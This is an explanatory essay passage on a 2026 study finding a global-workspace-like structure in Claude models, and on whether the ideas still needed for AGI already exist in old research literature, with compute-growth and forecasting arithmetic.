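A proposed part may also appear in a network without anyone designing it. In 1988 the psychologist Bernard Baars suggested that the brain consists of many specialised processes that work mostly unconsciously and in parallel. A person is conscious of the few items at a time that enter a "global workspace", which makes them available to all the processes. Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* traces the theory to earlier AI work, including Oliver Selfridge's Pandemonium, a 1950s image-recognition design with competing modules, and Allen Newell's image of experts sharing a blackboard. In 2017 Yoshua Bengio proposed building a similar bottleneck into neural networks.

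Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for such a structure in Anthropic's Claude models, which were not designed to have one. They measured how a small change in the activations $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer, at the same token and at later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

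Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$, and then by the table that turns final vectors into token scores, gives a list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to output, either immediately or later. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out $3^2 - 2$ silently while copying a sentence about a painting, the list showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, though neither word appeared in the output.

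They then tested whether the model uses these representations. They asked it to think of a sport and found "soccer" near the top of the list. When they replaced the "soccer" component with the "rugby" one, the model answered "rugby". To check whether other representations of a concept would work as well, they split the vectors for many concepts into the part their method picks out, which accounts for only 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. With changes of equal size, swapping the small part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

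The method selects for words that the model could say, so the contents unsurprisingly predict what the model reports. The results on silent reasoning are stronger evidence of a workspace. When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. They also trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, and most of the improvement disappeared when they removed the corresponding representations.

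The resemblance to Baars's theory is mainly functional. The contents are few, the model can report them and use them for many tasks, and instructions can partly control them. But a transformer has no obviously separate specialised processors, and information passes through its layers once per token instead of circulating as it does in the brain. Gurnee and colleagues also could not tell whether items compete for entry in the abrupt, all-or-nothing way that the brain theory describes. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

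Anthropic studied its own models, but outsiders have begun to examine the work. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the brain version of the theory, write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the Anthropic report changed partly in response to their questions.

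## Do the missing pieces of general intelligence already exist in print?

Almost every candidate for a missing piece of AGI, including replay and options, has been in the literature for at least twenty years. Some people conclude that building AGI mainly requires combining existing ideas, while others conclude that problems this old must be very hard. Two other groups give the old literature a smaller role. One thinks current methods need only more scale, and the other thinks nobody has yet had the decisive idea.

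### Four positions and who holds them

John Carmack, the programmer behind the game *Doom*, is the clearest advocate of the view that general intelligence can be assembled from published ideas. On the *Lex Fridman Podcast* in 2022, the host read out Carmack's written bet that people will one day find "clear antecedents of all the critical remaining steps for AGI" in today's literature. Carmack replied that this was likely. He expected AGI to require fewer than six more insights, each short enough for the back of an envelope, and a program of tens of thousands of lines that one person could write. Some of the insights might come from the 1990s or earlier, when researchers dropped clever ideas that had failed "with 12 neurons". Carmack thinks the big laboratories overlook such work because they mostly copy one another, usually within a month or two of an announcement.

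Jürgen Schmidhuber made a similar claim in 2018. "We have lots of the basic puzzle pieces already," he said in Bloomberg Businessweek's *This Man Is the Godfather the AI Community Wants to Forget*, and he thought that a small team like his could build an AGI. *AGI in the Alps* (2018), a blog post about the same profile, reproduces a longer and more cautious statement, apparently also his, that current commercial systems lack "something fundamental" because they can't inspect and improve their own learning algorithms, and that fixing this may take further breakthroughs. *Munich 1991* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2026) lists planning with world models and recursive self-improvement among the techniques that AGI needs in addition to networks like today's language models. Schmidhuber has worked on these since 1987–1990. He seems to believe that the right directions are already in print, but perhaps not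 the finished parts.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* draws a pessimistic conclusion from the same history. It points out that the problems on Hassabis's list, such as hierarchical planning and inventing scientific hypotheses, are decades old. Papers on hierarchical reinforcement learning, for example, go back to the early 1990s. Most of the new money goes into scaling up existing kinds of models, and Hassabis doesn't sound certain that his list is complete, so his estimate of three to five years seems unjustified. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, from the same forum, adds other problems, including data efficiency and reliability, and claims that language models have made no progress on any of them.

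Dario Amodei comes closest to saying that nothing is missing except scale. In a 2017 document called *The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis*, he argued that clever new methods matter little compared with a few basic quantities, and he told Dwarkesh Patel in 2026 that he still believes this. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* lists seven: computing power, the amount of data, its quality, the length of training, a training objective that keeps working at scale, and two conditions that keep the arithmetic stable. Old ideas still contribute to these, since residual connections and normalisation help with stability. In a survey for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, about three quarters of researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, though they answered before most of the recent progress.

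Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the field needs new research. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expects another age of research from 2026. *Sutskever Refuses to Answer the Q* quotes him on systems "that we don't know how to build". He also discussed with Dwarkesh Patel why people generalise better than models do. His position only loosely fits the view that the needed idea is still unwritten, because he doesn't rule out that an old paper contains it.

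*Foom and Doom 1*, a LessWrong post, argues that there could be a much more powerful kind of AI that nobody has found yet. An obvious objection is that somebody would have found it by now, given the money at stake. The post concedes that such oversights are rare but gives a few examples, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. Wheels and suitcases were both very old when they were combined, so that example equally supports Carmack's view that the missing pieces may already exist in print.

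### The argument for assembly

Carmack's reasoning can be set out like this:

1. Most parts of current models were in print decades before anyone used them at scale.
2. The parts that AGI still needs are therefore probably in print too.
3. Researchers can recognise those parts and make them work together without another hard invention.
4. So AGI is mainly a matter of assembly and could come soon.

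The history of embeddings, gates and expert layers supports the claim about current models, though most of the old designs needed changes to make them practical. The delta rule, for example, was 64 years old before models using it could be trained efficiently on long texts.

Assuming that the pattern also holds for the parts still missing is riskier. Embeddings, attention and the other examples are famous because they were revived, and counting only successes overstates how often old ideas prove useful. If the same decades produced 200 comparable proposals, nine successes would be a rate of 4.5%. Carmack's bet could still be right at a low rate, since every part of a future AGI could have an ancestor even if most old ideas were useless. But any particular old paper would be unlikely to contain one of those ancestors.

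Carmack could also win his bet even if the old literature helped no one. Researchers can reinvent an idea without knowing the original, and nearly any mechanism resembles an earlier one if it is described loosely enough.

The third premise is the weakest, and Carmack's own work is some evidence against it. In Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*, he said he had raised $20 million and wanted to find the missing insights before spending $100 million on hardware. He was then testing ideas from the 1970s to the 1990s. In 2022 he had called working with physical objects in real time an enormous handicap. But Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025) describes him presenting a robot that plays a real Atari console with a camera and a mechanical joystick. He had come to think that researchers were too comfortable in simulations that wait for the agent to move, and he described his company's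 task as solving fundamental open problems. If the missing parts were easy to recognise, a well-funded person who believed in them would probably have spent those years putting them together.

### Choosing among 200 old ideas

Suppose that AGI needs exactly three ideas from a list of 200 old proposals. The number of possible combinations is

$$\binom{200}{3} = \frac{200 \times 199 \times 198}{3 \times 2 \times 1} = 1{,}313{,}400$$

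A laboratory that ran 1,000 one-day tests at a time would need about three and a half years to try all the combinations. If AGI needs five ideas, still fewer than Carmack's six, there are 2.5 billion combinations, and the same laboratory would need almost 7,000 years.

These figures leave out the design details. If each idea can plausibly be built in ten ways, the 1.3 million combinations of three ideas become 1.3 billion. Ten is probably too low. Fast weights alone have had at least five update rules, and the choice among them determined how well the memory worked on real text.

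A laboratory could avoid a blind search by testing all 200 ideas separately, keeping the best one, testing the remaining 199 together with it, and then doing the same with the last 198. That takes only 597 tests, and it works if each idea already helps when added by itself. The forget gate and the delta rule met this condition, since each was useful alone and the combination was usually better. A method for preventing representation collapse would not meet it, because the method has no use until somebody builds a system whose representations can collapse.

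A helpful idea can fail a small test if its advantage appears only at scale, as the transformer might have on a 1990s workstation. In 1993, evaluating one change to a digit-reading network could take three weeks, so researchers compared designs on small samples and assumed that the winner would also win on the full dataset. That year, in *Learning Curves*, Corinna Cortes and colleagues at Bell Labs offered a partial remedy. They trained each design on several small samples, fitted a curve to the errors and extended it. This old idea has also come back, and laboratories now use scaling curves for the same purpose. If each test needs four sizes, the 597 tests become 2,388 training runs, which is still manageable. But the extended curves can be badly wrong when the real system is thousands of times larger than the tests.

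The difficulty of the search depends mostly on whether each missing idea helps on its own. If so, the view that general intelligence can be assembled from published ideas is fairly plausible. If several of the ideas are useless until all are in place, having them in print helps little.

### The argument for a long wait

The pessimistic argument from the forum post has a similar form:

1. AGI needs continual learning, hierarchical planning and the other abilities on Hassabis's list.
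2. Researchers have worked on these problems for decades without solving them.
3. A problem that has stayed open for decades will probably stay open for many more years.
4. So AGI is far off.

AGI may not need everything on the list. Amodei doubts that continual learning is necessary, and language models may learn large planning steps from text. Hassabis's January 2025 list also included reasoning, an even older problem, where progress has been very fast on questions with checkable answers. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), the best score on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath test was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version. Inventing a good hypothesis is a different ability from solving a set problem, so these results don't resolve every item on the list, but they show that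 progress on an item can be rapid after decades of slow work.

Research on these problems does go back decades. McCloskey and Cohen published their experiment on forgetting in 1989, and Dayan and Hinton published their work on managers and sub-managers in 1993. But for most of the time since, few people worked on these problems, and their networks were tiny. Language models have made some progress. GPT-3 could do some tasks after a few examples, which is a form of data efficiency, and large pre-trained networks forget less than small ones.

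One of the forum post's examples is also out of date. Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would soon write 90% of code, and the post notes that this had not happened by September, even at Anthropic. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts Claude's share of the company's merged code at over 80% in May 2026. If that figure is right, the prediction was early by a year or so, at least for Anthropic, which is a much smaller error than the post implies.

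The premise that old problems stay open is the most interesting one, because there is a rule for estimating such waits. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander uses Lindy's law, which predicts that something will typically go on for about as long as it already has. In its simplest form, after $a$ years of waiting, the probability of having to wait at least $t$ more is

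$$P = \frac{a}{a + t}$$

If the last advance came $a$ years ago, the probability of going another $t$ years without an equally important one is one half when $t = a$ and three quarters when $t = a/3$. The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives an even chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. If AGI requires something as big as deep learning itself, which Alexander dates to 2010, there is a 25% chance within about five years. He concludes that even someone who believes language models will never become AGI has to take the next few years seriously.

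Alexander counts from the last big breakthrough, but the same rule supports the forum post if we count, as the post does, from the earlier date when the problem was first stated. Catastrophic forgetting has been a known problem for 37 years, which gives an even chance of a solution within another 37 and a 25% chance within 12. Neither starting point is obviously right, and the rule gives no way to choose between them. Alexander expects progress to be faster than his estimate because the number of researchers has grown so much, and that growth would shorten the 37 years too.

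It also matters how many separate advances are needed. If three problems each have a 25% chance of a solution within three years, and the solutions are independent, the chance of solving all three is

$$0.25^3 \approx 1.6\%$$

If one advance would solve all of these problems, the chance of solving them all is still 25%. The forum post proposes asking forecasters about continual learning, hierarchical planning and the other problems one at a time, and suggests that most people would then expect AGI later. They probably would, but they should only to the extent that the problems are separate. The transformer was a single advance that improved translation, programming and question answering.

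### How long an idea waits for computing power

The long waits of the past are a poor guide to future ones, because the speed of computing growth has changed. If an idea needs $F$ times as much computing as its inventor had, and the available amount grows by a factor of $g$ each year, the wait in years is

$$t = \frac{\log F}{\log g}$$

Malinga (2022), in *Computational evolution leads to smarter AI*, reports Schmidhuber's rule of thumb that computing has become ten times cheaper every five years since 1941. At that rate, an idea that needs a billion times more computing becomes affordable on a fixed budget after 45 years. But AI companies have also raised their budgets greatly, and computing for the largest training runs has recently grown roughly fivefold a year, which would shorten the wait to about 13 years.

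| Additional computing needed | Wait at tenfold growth every five years | Wait at fivefold growth every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 15 years | 4 years |
| 1 million times | 30 years | 9 years |
| 1 billion times | 45 years | 13 years |

For an idea from 1991, computing would have grown at the slower rate first, increasing about 16,000-fold by 2012. If the faster growth began then, the rest of the billion-fold increase would have taken only seven more years, until 2019. The first three quarters of the wait would have provided less than half of the necessary orders of magnitude.

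This calculation gives some support to Amodei. At fivefold growth a year, the 352-fold disadvantage that Gundlach and colleagues estimated for the LSTM amounts to a delay of only 3.6 years. A worse design can catch up fairly soon through scale alone if it uses the hardware efficiently, which the original LSTM could not do.

Computing can't keep growing fivefold a year until it has increased another billionfold, though. That would take about 13 years, in which computing would become about 400 times cheaper by Schmidhuber's rule, so spending would have to rise 2.7 million-fold. A training run that costs $100 million now would cost over $250 trillion, more than twice the world's annual economic output. It would therefore take much longer than 13 years before anyone could try an idea that needs a billion times the computing of today's largest runs.

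Most dormant ideas are in the opposite situation, because their inventors had so little computing power. LeCun's digit reader took about $6 \times 10^{10}$ operations to train. A billion times that is $6 \times 10^{19}$, which a single modern AI processor doing 400 trillion operations a second can finish in two days. A graduate student could therefore find out within a week whether a proposal from 1990 lacked only computing power. This makes Carmack's search practical, but many dormant ideas have had enough computing power available for years, so if they still don't work, they are probably missing something else as well.

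ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, and Alexander thinks most of those years went into scaling up. The large computers now exist, so a laboratory could quickly give a new method all the computing it needs. He expects the companies to stay with language models for as long as scaling works, and then to try the other proposals they already have.

The history of the delta rule suggests that this is too optimistic. The rule took five years to get from its first language models in 2021 to Kimi K3, and hardly any of that time was spent waiting for bigger computers. Someone had to find the block method, and then laboratories had to convince themselves the result was worth the risk. For the success of the 1991 ideas, akmaier credits both several generations of hardware and patient experiments by thousands of researchers. Faster computers don't remove the need for people to do those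 experiments, although AI systems that run them might.

### Whether automated research shortens the search

Carmack complained on the Lex Fridman Podcast that nobody can read all the papers in machine learning, let alone the forgotten ones. A language model can read them easily. If 10,000 old papers average 10,000 tokens each, they total 100 million tokens, which would fill Kimi K3's context window 100 times. The remaining work is to pick the promising ideas, build them, test them and judge the results.

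The companies' own measures suggest that AI systems are getting much better at building and testing. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that month that over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

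Independent evidence is less favourable, at least on the agents' judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A second run of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases are very few, and researchers may be hard to satisfy with another answer to a question they have already written a paper on. Still, the outcome is consistent with the companies' reports that agents can do most of the practical work while people choose the questions and judge the answers.

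Computing time limits how much agents can speed up the testing of old ideas. Suppose testing one idea takes a researcher four weeks of programming and then one week of computing. An agent that programs instantly makes each test five times faster, which is the most that faster programming can achieve. Agents can also work on many ideas in parallel, but then they compete for the same processors.

More tests also produce more false leads. If chance makes 1% of useless combinations look good in a small experiment, trying all 1,313,400 combinations of three would yield about 13,000 apparent successes. Somebody would have to decide which of them to test again at larger scale. Automated research should therefore help most where a small experiment gives a reliable answer, as with a faster algorithm for a known formula. An agent could plausibly find the block method for the delta rule, for example,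 because a program can check that the fast version gives the same result as the slow one and measure how long each takes.

None of these measures tests whether AI systems can revive old ideas, and no such test seems to have been published. It would be hard to test current models convincingly on past cases, because a model asked to pick the best ideas of 1991 will have read about the LSTM and mixtures of experts and could answer from memory. Researchers could instead train a model only on text from before 2012, ask it to rank the proposals of the previous decades, and see whether it ranked fast weights above capsule-like designs and other failures. Or they could have a current model choose 20 dormant ideas, publish the list alongside 20 chosen by experts and 20 drawn at random, and give each the same budget for development. If the model's choices did clearly better than the random ones, that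 would be the first direct evidence that automated research can find useful ideas in old papers.

Forecasts of AGI currently differ by about two decades, partly because forecasters define it differently. In July 2026, the forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported medians of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Both medians are based on a stricter definition and are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100.
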